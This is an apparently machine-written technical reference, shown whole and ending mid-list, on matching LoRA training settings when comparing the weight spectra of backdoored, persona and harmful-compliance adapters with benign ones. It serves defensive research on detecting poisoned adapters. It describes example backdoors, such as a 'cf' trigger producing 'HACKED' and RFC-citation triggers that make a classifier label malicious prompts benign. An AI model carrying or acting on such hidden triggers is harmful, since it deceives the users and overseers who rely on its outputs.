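# Matching training settings when comparing the weight spectra of LoRA adapters trained on different behaviours

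## What does it mean to compare the weight spectra of two adapters?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large neural network by freezing its original weights and training a small add-on, the LoRA adapter, which other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model. Public repositories such as Hugging Face Hub host very large numbers of adapters, and users usually can't check how a publisher trained them. Several research groups have therefore asked whether they can tell from an adapter's weights what it was trained to do. They mostly look at the singular values of the adapter's weight changes, comparing adapters that have a suspicious behaviour with ordinary ones. But those singular values also depend on how the training was run.

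### From an adapter to its spectrum

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer contains many weight matrices, or modules. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds an update:

ΔW = γBA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, so A and B together hold few numbers. The scaling factor γ is usually α/r, where α is a constant the developer picks. Training starts with random Gaussian values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapter changes nothing at first. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

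Most of the statistics below describe the update ΔW rather than the matrices A and B stored in the file, because two files can hold quite different numbers and still alter the model identically. As *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) points out, for any invertible r × r matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A has exactly the same product as B and A.

Any matrix ΔW has a singular value decomposition, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. ΔW stretches an input along the i-th column of V by a factor of σᵢ. An update of rank r has at most r non-zero singular values, and the ordered list of them is the module's weight spectrum. The spectrum takes little compute to obtain. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) first factor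 B and A to get an r × r core matrix with the same non-zero singular values, so for a rank-16 adapter they decompose only a 16 × 16 matrix.

An adapter has one spectrum per module, and researchers differ in which spectra they use and how they summarize them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics on each of the four attention matrices in a single layer, for 20 numbers per adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) covers 196 modules and reduces them to means, maxima, minima and standard deviations across modules. "The spectra differ" can therefore mean a shift in one matrix of one layer or in an average over the whole network.

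### Why inspect the weights without running the model

Three behaviours recur in this research. A backdoor is a response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an example from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, an adapter outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. A persona is a lasting character or trait, such as sycophancy, that affects the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Harmful compliance is carrying out dangerous requests that the model should refuse.

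Backdoors are the strongest reason to look at weights, because a tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of prompts and see nothing odd. Lelle assumes a defender who has the adapter and the base model but not the training data or the trigger. The backdoor in Lelle's tests responded to citations of RFCs (internet standards documents). When the test phrases included no RFC citation, the behavioural tests missed four or five of 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the score used, at a threshold that raised no false alarms on the clean ones. A weight statistic needs no test phrases. The effort of testing matters too, since a repository may have to screen many adapters before anybody runs them.

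A tester can at least check for harmful compliance by asking harmful questions. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, does this with a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. But Paul argues that behavioural tests are slow, expensive and can be gamed, and that a check on the weights could run as soon as somebody uploads an adapter.

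### The statistics

Paul sorts spectral statistics into three families, a useful division because training settings affect each family differently. Magnitude statistics grow with the size of the update. Shape statistics describe how the spectrum is spread, regardless of its size. Direction statistics compare the adapter's singular vectors with those of a reference adapter.

The table applies the definitions to an invented module with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. The last column shows the same module with γ doubled after training, which changes the singular values to 8, 4, 2 and 2. All the values were calculated for this reference.

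| Statistic | Formula | Family | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | After doubling γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Magnitude | 4 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | Magnitude | 4.69 | 9.38 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | Shape | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spectral entropy (H) | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | Shape | 1.21 nats | 1.21 nats |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | Shape | 3.36 | 3.36 |
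| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | Shape | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | Shape | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Kurtosis of entries | Fourth standardised moment of the entries of ΔW | Shape | Needs the full matrix | Unchanged |
| Cosine to a reference | Cosine of the angle between matching singular vectors | Direction | Needs both adapters | Unchanged |

The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW, so it measures the total size of the change. Larger matrices tend to have larger norms because they have more entries, so Lelle divides the norm by the square root of the number of entries to put modules of different sizes on one scale.

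The entropy is calculated from each singular value's share of their total. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If one direction had the entire total, the entropy would be zero and the effective rank would be 1. If all four shares were equal, the entropy would reach its maximum of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the effective rank would be 4. The maximum depends on r, which is one reason for caution when comparing adapters with different ranks.

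The same spectrum has an effective rank of 3.36 and a stable rank of 1.375, and neither number is a mistake. Stable rank and participation ratio use squared singular values, so the largest one dominates. Effective rank uses the values unsquared and gives the small ones more say. Some of the gap comes from the formulas themselves: when both start from the same shares, the participation ratio can never exceed the exponential of the entropy, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) adds that entropy is the more sensitive of the two to the tail. Suppose the two smallest values in the example drop from 1 to 0.1. By the same kind of calculation, effective rank falls by 35 per cent, from 3.36 to 2.18, while stable rank falls by 9 per cent, from 1.375 to 1.25. (Its name refers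 to this steadiness: *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) describes it as essentially unchanged when the matrix changes slightly.)

This matters because the tail may hold little of what the adapter learned. Hu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same model and found that only the top singular direction overlapped substantially between them. They suggested that the other directions might contain mostly random noise accumulated during training. If they are right, a difference in entropy could come largely from noise in the tail, so it is sensible to check whether stable rank differs too.

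Papers use similar names for different statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues define energy concentration as in the table, which gives 0.50. Paul uses "concentration" for the fraction of variance in the top singular value, usually read as σ₁²/Σσᵢ². This is the reciprocal of the stable rank and equals 0.73 in the example. At the start of training, B is zero. *MLoRA* (2026) points out that normalised spectral statistics are undefined for a zero matrix, so an untrained adapter has no spectral shape to compare.

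Kurtosis fits the shape family imperfectly because the singular values alone do not determine it. It is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest, and rescaling the matrix does not change it. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere has one non-zero singular value, equal to 1. So does a rank-one 4 × 4 matrix with eight entries of ¼ and eight of −¼. The first matrix has a kurtosis of about 14, and the second has a kurtosis of exactly 1 (also calculated for this reference). Two groups of adapters can therefore differ in kurtosis even if their spectra are identical.

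Direction statistics need a reference. Paul averages benign adapters into a "healthy centroid" and takes the cosine between each of an adapter's leading left singular vectors and the corresponding vector of the centroid. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a sign convention or take absolute values. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces, using an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1.

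### Reading a difference between groups

Most papers on the subject use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to report how well a statistic separates two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Lelle compares 30 poisoned adapters with 4 benign ones, which makes 120 pairs, so a reported AUC of 0.992 means that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 119 of them.

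An AUC near zero means that a classifier separates the groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Paul reports an AUC of 0.00 for a classifier trained to recognise drifted adapters made by one training method and then tested on adapters made by another. It gave every one of the new adapters a lower drift score than every adapter of the familiar kind. Because the order can flip from one base model to another, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC for single statistics. That is reasonable as a description, but the figure can never fall below 0.5, which makes small groups look better separated than they should. With three adapters in each group and no real difference between the groups, perfect separation in one order or the other occurs one time in ten (2 of the 20 possible arrangements).

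A high AUC shows that the groups differ, but not why. Suppose a researcher trains 20 benign adapters at one learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights) and 20 poisoned adapters at double that rate. If the higher rate alone produces larger updates, σ₁ will separate the groups perfectly, even without the trigger in the data. Because the behaviour and the learning rate changed together, the comparison is confounded, and the researcher cannot tell which of them changed the spectrum. Testing new adapters from the same two recipes does not solve this, but the researcher could train some benign adapters at the higher rate and check whether the classifier flags them.

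Training settings can leave detectable traces in a model's weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, then trained further classifiers to recover those settings from the weights. They could recover a good deal, including the optimiser, and the initialisation method left the most distinctive trace. Those were complete networks, but Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) found something similar in LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. They varied the number of training images from one to six and kept every other hyperparameter fixed. Smaller sets produced larger singular values, which they attributed to faster overfitting. Using only the spectra, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the exact number of images 69 per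 cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. Using only the Frobenius norm, it reached 65 per cent. The size of the effect may differ in language models, but anybody who compares a small harmful dataset with a large benign one should expect some spectral difference from dataset size alone.

Comparing only the shape statistics, and dropping the magnitude ones, is not enough to correct for mismatched training settings. Doubling γ after training only rescales the spectrum, but a different learning rate or rank changes training itself and can also change the spectrum's shape.

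### Matched comparisons

In a matched comparison, two groups of adapters share a configuration and differ only in the behaviour taught. The configuration includes the base model, the modules that receive an update, the rank, α, the learning rate, the weight decay, the length of training and every other setting except the random seed, which sets the initial values of A and the order of the data. Two adapters trained on the same behaviour with different seeds will have somewhat different spectra, so each group needs adapters from several seeds, and the useful comparison is between the groups rather than between two individual adapters.

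Lelle's main experiment comes close to the definition. Every adapter has rank 16, α of 16, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay of 0.01 and 200 training steps of 16 examples each. The clean adapters learn to classify prompts as malicious or benign from 546 examples. The poisoned ones learn from the same 546 plus a few malicious prompts that carry the trigger and the label "benign". Lelle adds these examples instead of replacing clean ones in order to hold the exposure to clean data constant, but the poisoned adapters still see slightly less of it. Both kinds of adapter train on 3,200 examples, and with 25 poisoned examples in the set, about 140 of the 3,200 are poisoned (a calculation made for this reference). This small difference is hard to avoid, because adding something to a fixed amount of training displaces something else.

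A matched comparison shows whether teaching a particular behaviour changes the spectrum for a given base model and settings. A defender scanning a repository has a harder problem, because the adapters come from strangers who chose their own settings and may not have published all of them. A statistic that separates the groups when settings are matched can still be useless to that defender if ordinary variation in settings changes it more than the backdoor does. If a statistic separates groups only when their settings differ, it has not been shown to respond to the behaviour.

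## How should rank, scaling factor, learning rate and weight decay be held fixed?

The effect of one LoRA setting depends on the others, so two adapters with the same learning rate can still learn at very different speeds. Matching two groups of adapters therefore requires knowing how each setting affects the spectrum and which other settings can offset that effect. Worked numbers below without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

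### Rank

Rank limits the shape statistics. For adapters of rank r, the maximum entropy is ln r, which is 2.08 nats at rank 8, 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32. Effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio can't exceed r, and energy concentration can't fall below 1/r. If the poisoned adapters have rank 8 and the benign ones rank 32, a difference in entropy may come entirely from the difference in rank.

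Dividing the entropy by ln r gives every adapter a score between 0 and 1 and removes the rank-dependent ceiling, but it can also give identical updates different scores. Suppose adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32 all learn the same four equally strong directions and leave the rest at zero. Each has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but after the division their scores are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40 respectively.

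Real adapters usually also have a tail of small singular values. If the four strong directions have a singular value of 1 and every other direction has 0.05, going from rank 8 to rank 32 raises the raw entropy from 1.58 to 2.46 nats but lowers the divided entropy from 0.76 to 0.71. Which adapter looks more concentrated therefore depends on the normalisation.

The division also can't undo the effect of rank on training. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on a sentence-pair classification task. At rank 768, the effective rank of the update stayed above 100 when they set α to 2r and below 50 when they set α to 8. Both adapters had a maximum possible effective rank of 768 and neither came near it, so the difference between them came from training.

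The matching rule is to give both groups the same rank in every module. If a collection already contains several ranks, the analyst can compare poisoned with benign adapters at each rank separately and then combine the results. Cutting a rank-32 adapter down to its top eight singular values doesn't help, since training at rank 8 would have produced a different update. (The rank ablation on backdoored adapters comes up later, with the other controlled comparisons.)

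### Scaling factor

Developers choose α, which affects the model only through γ. Three conventions for computing γ from α are common. Some developers keep α fixed and divide it by r. Others raise α in proportion to r, often as α = 2r, which keeps γ constant. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides α by √r.

| Convention | γ at rank 8 | γ at rank 16 | γ at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 16, γ = α/r | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
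| α = 2r, γ = α/r | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 16, γ = α/√r | 5.66 | 4 | 2.83 |

Two adapters with α = 16 and rank 32 can differ in γ by a factor of 5.66 if only one was trained with rank stabilisation.

The third convention comes from Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*. The reasoning is easiest to see in the first training step. B starts at zero, so the first step moves only B. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the update after that step is

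ΔW₁ = −ηγ²GA₀ᵀA₀

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix and A₀ is the random starting value of A. The product A₀ᵀA₀ is a sum of r random pieces, so on average it grows in proportion to r, and the first update grows as γ²r. With γ = α/r this shrinks as rank rises. With constant γ it grows. With γ = α/√r it stays the same.

Kalajdzievski proved a more general version for very large ranks, showing that only a scaling factor proportional to 1/√r keeps the adapter's outputs and gradients at a stable size throughout training. He then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048, with one constant learning rate. Every rank reached a similar loss under α/r, and the gradients collapsed at high rank, whereas the higher ranks reached a lower loss under α/√r.

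Most LoRA training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, though, and these optimizers divide out the overall size of the gradient. Each entry of B then moves by about η in the first step, whatever the value of γ, so ΔW₁ is proportional to γ rather than γ². Its effect on the module's output grows roughly as ηγr, which stays constant across ranks when γ = α/r. This fits Kalajdzievski's AdamW runs, in which rank barely changed the loss under α/r, but neither scaling convention makes adapters of different ranks interchangeable.

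All spectral statistics should be computed on γBA, not on the stored product BA. If two adapters of rank 8 and rank 32 both use α = 16 under the first convention, γ is 2 for one and 0.5 for the other, so when their stored products have equal norms, the norms of their actual updates differ fourfold. Leaving out γ doesn't change shape statistics within one module, but if α was set separately for each module, it distorts any norm or spectrum that pools several modules. The norm of A or B alone is even less informative, because neither factor determines ΔW by itself.

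For a matched comparison, the two groups need the same scaling factor γ in each module. Using the same α ensures this only if the rank and scaling convention also match.

### Trading scaling factor against learning rate

Suppose one group has twice the γ of another but the same learning rate. Under Adam, we can calculate exactly how far apart they are if we ignore gradient clipping and epsilon (the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero).

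Take a run whose scaling factor is cγ, with factors A and B, learning rate η and decay coefficient λ. Define rescaled factors Ã = √c·A and B̃ = √c·B. Then

cγBA = γB̃Ã

so the run makes exactly the same change to the model as one with scaling factor γ and factors B̃ and Ã. It remains to find the settings that would make Adam produce B̃ and Ã:

- Ã starts √c times larger than A, so the initial scale of A must be √c times larger. B̃ starts at zero, as before.
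- Rescaling a factor rescales its gradient by a constant, which Adam ignores. A moves by η in a typical step, so Ã moves by √c·η, and the learning rate must be √c times larger.
- AdamW also multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step. To keep that product unchanged with the larger learning rate, λ must be √c times smaller.

Multiplying γ by c is therefore the same as multiplying the learning rate and the initial scale of A by √c and dividing the decay coefficient by √c. The table gives the equivalent settings for raising α alone, starting from a run with α = 16, rank 16, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and weight decay of 0.01.

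| Change made | Equivalent run at α = 16: learning rate | Initial scale of A | Decay coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.0100 |
| α raised to 32 | 2.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.41 | 0.0071 |
| α raised to 64 | 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.0050 |

Two runs with the same learning rate but different α are therefore not matched. In the last row, the run with α = 64 behaves like one with double the learning rate, even though both configuration files list 2 × 10⁻⁴.

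Lowering the learning rate until the two runs agree adjusts only one of the three quantities, and the choice of which to adjust can affect the loss. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained Llama 3 models on instruction and reasoning data while sweeping α, learning rate and rank together. From a baseline of α = 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, raising α reached a lower loss than raising the learning rate did at any value.

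The paper explains this by splitting each step into two parts. The "signal" comes from changing one factor while the other stays fixed, and under Adam it is proportional to αη. The "drift" comes from changing both factors at once and is proportional to αη². Quadrupling α therefore multiplies both by 4, while quadrupling η multiplies the signal by 4 and the drift by 16.

This is consistent with the exchange rule, because the paper's learning-rate path leaves the initial scale of A unchanged. If the learning rate and the initial scale are both multiplied by √c, the signal and the drift are both multiplied by c, as they are when α is multiplied by c. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) similarly treats learning rate, scaling factor and initialisation as three ways of regulating the size of the weight update.

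Holding the product γη constant is another partial fix. It equalises the first step under Adam, when B is still zero, but the runs can differ afterwards. Under plain gradient descent, the exchange rule must raise the learning rate by a factor of c instead of √c. Clipping makes the rule approximate, because the gradients of A and B are both proportional to γ and a run with a larger γ therefore reaches a given clipping threshold more often.

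Keeping γ and the initial distribution of A identical in both groups is safest. If one group has already been trained with a different γ, a researcher can train a comparison group with all three compensating changes, but has to set the scale of A by hand.

### Learning rate when ranks differ

With rank and the scaling factor γ fixed, matching the learning rate means using the same value for every adapter. If the ranks differ, no single choice is correct. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) works out how the best learning rate then depends on the way the developer set up the adapter.

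They consider one trainable module of width n and replace Adam with an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. When A starts random and B starts at zero, each step changes the module's output by an amount that grows as the larger of ηγr and η²γrn. Keeping the second term constant as the model and the rank grow gives η ∝ 1/√(γrn). Substituting the three conventions for γ gives the first three rows below. The fourth row is for B starting random and A starting at zero.

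| Starts random | Scaling factor | Best learning rate as rank grows | From rank 8 to rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant (α ∝ r) | Falls as 1/√r | Halves |
| A | α/√r, α fixed | Falls as r^(−1/4) | Falls by 29 per cent |
| A | α/r, α fixed | Stays the same | No change |
| B | Constant (α ∝ r) | Stays the same | No change |

Chen and colleagues tested the first, third and fourth cases on language, vision, image-generation and reinforcement-learning tasks, trying learning rates a factor of two apart. In the two cases where theory predicts that the best learning rate does not change with rank, the best rates for different ranks were mostly within a factor of two of one another. In the first case, the best rate decreased as rank increased, roughly as predicted, with some exceptions. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ranks 16 and 64 shared the same best rate, which they attribute to the coarse grid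 and a flat loss curve. They also warn that the theory is least accurate at small ranks, which most detection studies use.

Other experiments support this. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports learning-rate sweeps at nine ranks with α = 2r. On a mathematics dataset, the best rate under Adam fell from 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 512, a factor of about 14. The 1/√r rule predicts 16. The match may be less close than it looks, because 10⁻³ was the highest rate in the sweep and the true best at low rank may be higher. For the α/r convention, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also found that the best rate was approximately independent of rank.

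Ignoring this can produce a false finding about rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studied a persona-like trait. A "teacher" model, told to love cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. Earlier work by Nief and colleagues had reported that the trait transferred best at middling ranks. When Feng and colleagues set α = r and tuned the learning rate separately at each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 instead of peaking at middling ranks. They measured behaviour, not singular values, but a claim that rank changes the spectrum could be wrong for the same reason.

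These scaling rules are designed to give a low loss or stable learning. Two adapters of different ranks, each trained at its best learning rate, may be equally well trained and still have different spectra. Someone who has to vary the rank can use the rules to choose a sensible learning rate to try first, but the comparison across ranks still won't be matched.

### How strongly the learning rate can change a spectrum

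Research on intruder dimensions provides the clearest measurements of what these settings do. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of a pretrained matrix W₀ with those of the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW. After full fine-tuning, the leading singular vectors still resembled those of W₀. After LoRA, some leading vectors had low cosine similarity to every singular vector of W₀. The researchers called these intruder dimensions and usually counted them among the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix.

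Intruder dimensions are a property of the whole fine-tuned matrix, not of the adapter alone. But they depend directly on the largest singular value of ΔW, one of the adapter statistics defined earlier, and they are very sensitive to the training settings.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters at several learning rates with every other hyperparameter fixed. After five epochs, the adapters had similar test accuracy but very different numbers of intruder dimensions, with more at higher learning rates. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much the model had forgotten of its original training, and no significant correlation with test accuracy. Two groups of adapters can therefore do their task similarly well and still differ in their weights because of the learning rate alone.

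Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to predict when an intruder appears. A weak new direction gets lost among the singular vectors that W₀ already has, while a strong enough one becomes a leading singular vector in its own right. They estimate the critical strength θ̄ from the singular values σᵢ of W₀, using a result from random matrix theory. For a matrix with p singular values and a ratio q of short side to long side, they compute

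φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z)[qφ(z) + (1 − q)/z]

θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

with z₀ slightly above the largest singular value of W₀. The adapter's strongest direction has strength γσ₁(BA), so the module reaches the threshold when somebody multiplies the update by

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

If s* is below 1, the formula predicts that the adapter has intruders as trained. The denominator is the largest singular value of ΔW, so any setting that raises it, whether γ, the learning rate or the length of training, brings the module closer to having an intruder.

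Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters and 9,840 scans of individual matrices. Its prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold 82 per cent of the time. As they acknowledge, assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold does slightly better, at 83 per cent, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula also separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89, which is more convincing. Trained adapters tended to produce intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

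When matching training settings, the measurements matter more than the formula. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters for Mistral-7B on mathematics problems at six learning rates, with γ = 2.

| Peak learning rate | Matrices with an intruder dimension |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 27% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 93% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

Halving the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ cut the share from 91 to 27 per cent. The median measured threshold rose from 0.65 to 1.49, which implies that the largest singular value of a typical update fell by a little more than half. The adapter was no worse at its task at the lower rate. It solved 68.8 per cent of the 500 test problems, compared with 64.6 per cent at the higher rate, a difference that could be noise.

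In the same experiments, the task affected the results less than the learning rate did. At the higher learning rate, rank-256 Mistral adapters had intruders in 91 per cent of matrices after training on mathematics, 79 per cent for code, 68 per cent for chat and 61 per cent for summarisation. A twofold change in learning rate moved the figure by 64 percentage points, about twice the largest gap between tasks, which was 30 points. These are mostly single runs on benign data, and a backdoor or persona might affect the spectrum differently. Still, anybody who finds such a gap between harmful and benign adapters should first check that the learning rates were equal.

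Scaling conventions had large effects too. At rank 64 and the same learning rate, switching from ordinary scaling to α/√r raised the share of matrices with intruders from 66 to 96 per cent in Mistral and from 1 to 66 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The base model also matters. Under the same recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91 per cent of matrices in Mistral and none in OLMo-2, so matching every other setting does not make adapters from different base models comparable.

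Shuttleworth and colleagues saw fewer intruder dimensions at high rank, whereas Xie and Alanwar saw more, with the share in Mistral rising from 49 per cent at rank 8 to 91 per cent at rank 256. The learning rate may explain part of this difference. Xie and Alanwar kept it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every rank. In their RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues set α = 2r and held the product of α and the learning rate at 2.4 × 10⁻³. The learning rate must therefore have fallen from 1.2 × 10⁻³ at rank 1 to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 64, while γ stayed at 2. This is a 64-fold reduction, compared with an eightfold one under Chen and colleagues' rule. The effect of rank in these RoBERTa experiments thus includes the effect of changing the learning rate, which Xie and Alanwar held fixed. The groups also used different models and counted intruders differently, so the learning rate may not account for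 all of the disagreement.

Comparing only adapters whose updates have equal norms would not solve the problem, because those updates can still differ in shape and direction. Xie and Alanwar tested this with artificial updates of equal Frobenius norm. An update concentrated in one randomly placed direction produced intruders in every matrix they tried. When they spread the same norm over 16 directions, intruders appeared only at about three times the strength. When they aligned the update with the leading directions of W₀, no intruders appeared at any strength.

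### Schedule, warmup and optimizer

Papers often report only the peak learning rate, but the rate usually changes during training. Over 200 steps, a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ adds up to 0.04, while a rate that starts there and falls linearly to zero adds up to about 0.02. Under Adam, this sum roughly limits how far a weight can move, so the constant schedule allows about twice as much movement.

The studies in this section used different learning rate schedules. Kalajdzievski kept the rate constant. Shuttleworth and colleagues raised it over the first 6 per cent of training, a period called the warmup, then lowered it linearly. Chen and colleagues used a 5 per cent warmup, then lowered the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Two groups of adapters should share the same peak rate, schedule shape, warmup length and final rate. If a schedule stretches to fit the number of steps,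 changing the length of training changes the rate at every step, which is one more reason to settle training length first.

The optimizer should also be matched. The exchange rule differs between Adam and plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each step roughly equal, so it probably flattens an adapter's spectrum directly. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* also found that Muon and Adam had different best learning rates at several ranks, such as 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Muon and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Adam at rank 16 on the mathematics data. Using the same learning rate for both therefore doesn't make the runs comparable. Adam's own constants, the clipping threshold, and any difference between the learning rates of A and B should be matched too, since some LoRA variants train the two factors at different speeds.

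### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. For a LoRA adapter it acts only on A and B. AdamW updates each entry w of either matrix as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where λ is the decay coefficient and u is Adam's normalised gradient. If the loss never touched a weight, so that u was always zero, T steps would shrink it to about exp(−λΣη) of its starting value, where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

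The shrinkage from weight decay can be negligible or very large. With a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ falling linearly over 200 steps and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the exponent is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by about 0.02 per cent. With a constant rate of 10⁻³ over 10,000 steps and a coefficient of 0.1, the exponent is 1 and the weight shrinks by about 63 per cent. If both LoRA factors shrank that much, their product would shrink by about 86 per cent.

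Lelle's main experiment used the same peak learning rate, number of steps and weight decay coefficient as the first example. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, decay would have shrunk a weight that received no gradient updates by only 0.04 per cent. A small mismatch in decay could therefore hardly have mattered, though it could matter a great deal in a long run with strong decay.

Decay can also change the shape of the spectrum, because penalising two factors differs from penalising their product. Among all the pairs A and B that give the same ΔW, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), with Frobenius norms, is

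(1/γ) Σσᵢ(ΔW)

A penalty on the squared size of A and B acts like a penalty on the nuclear norm of the update (the sum of its singular values), as long as training keeps the two factors balanced. The penalty is stronger when γ is small, which is another consequence of the exchange rule.

In the simplest case, a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW multiplies every singular value by the same number, which leaves the shape of the spectrum unchanged. A nuclear-norm penalty in the same setting subtracts the same amount from each singular value, which changes the shape. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each value in the earlier table's spectrum of 4, 2, 1 and 1 gives 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Energy concentration rises from 0.50 to 0.58, effective rank falls from 3.36 to 2.93, and stable rank falls from 1.375 to 1.22. The adapter looks more concentrated because the smallest singular values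 shrink by the largest proportion, although it may have learned the same thing.

This result doesn't fully apply to LoRA training with AdamW. AdamW's decay step multiplies every entry of A and B by the same factor, so by itself it shrinks all the singular values of BA in proportion, leaving the shape of the spectrum unchanged. The shape changes only because gradient updates keep rebuilding the directions that reduce the loss while the others fade. AdamW also applies decay separately from the normalised gradient, so it doesn't minimise the loss plus a fixed squared penalty, as the nuclear-norm result assumes. Finally, LoRA starts unbalanced, with A random and B zero, and a short run may end long before the two factors become balanced. The nuclear norm is a good guide to how strong, prolonged decay changes the spectrum, but it can't provide a correction factor for adapters trained with different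 decay coefficients.

Weight decay can change the behaviour an adapter learns as well as its spectrum. Feng and colleagues added a decay step to the LoRA factors in their experiments with a cat-loving teacher. With 10,000 training examples and no decay, rank-256 students barely picked up the preference for cats. With well-chosen decay, they picked it up about as strongly as rank-8 students trained without decay, or more so. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simpler solutions, which in this case happen to carry the trait. If a researcher trained persona adapters with decay and benign adapters without it, the decay could alter both how strongly the persona adapters learned their behaviour and how their singular values were spread.

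Both groups need the same decay coefficient, applied to the same matrices in the same way. Adam with an L2 penalty and AdamW apply decay differently, even with the same coefficient. Since the shrinkage also depends on the learning rate, it helps to report λΣη, the coefficient times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Two groups with a coefficient of 0.01 but a tenfold difference in learning rate differ tenfold in that total.

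## How should token budget, training data and random seeds be matched?

The number of steps affects both the total weight decay in a run and how far Adam can move the weights. But two groups of adapters can take the same number of steps while one trains on fifteen times as many tokens. Calculations without a cited source are this reference's own.

### Five measures of training length

- Optimizer steps are the updates to A and B.
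- Examples drawn are the steps multiplied by the batch size, counting repeats.
- Passes over the data, or epochs, are the examples drawn divided by the number of distinct examples.
- Total tokens, or the token budget, are all the tokens in the examples drawn, including prompts.
- Loss-bearing tokens are those on which the trainer computes the loss, often only the answers.

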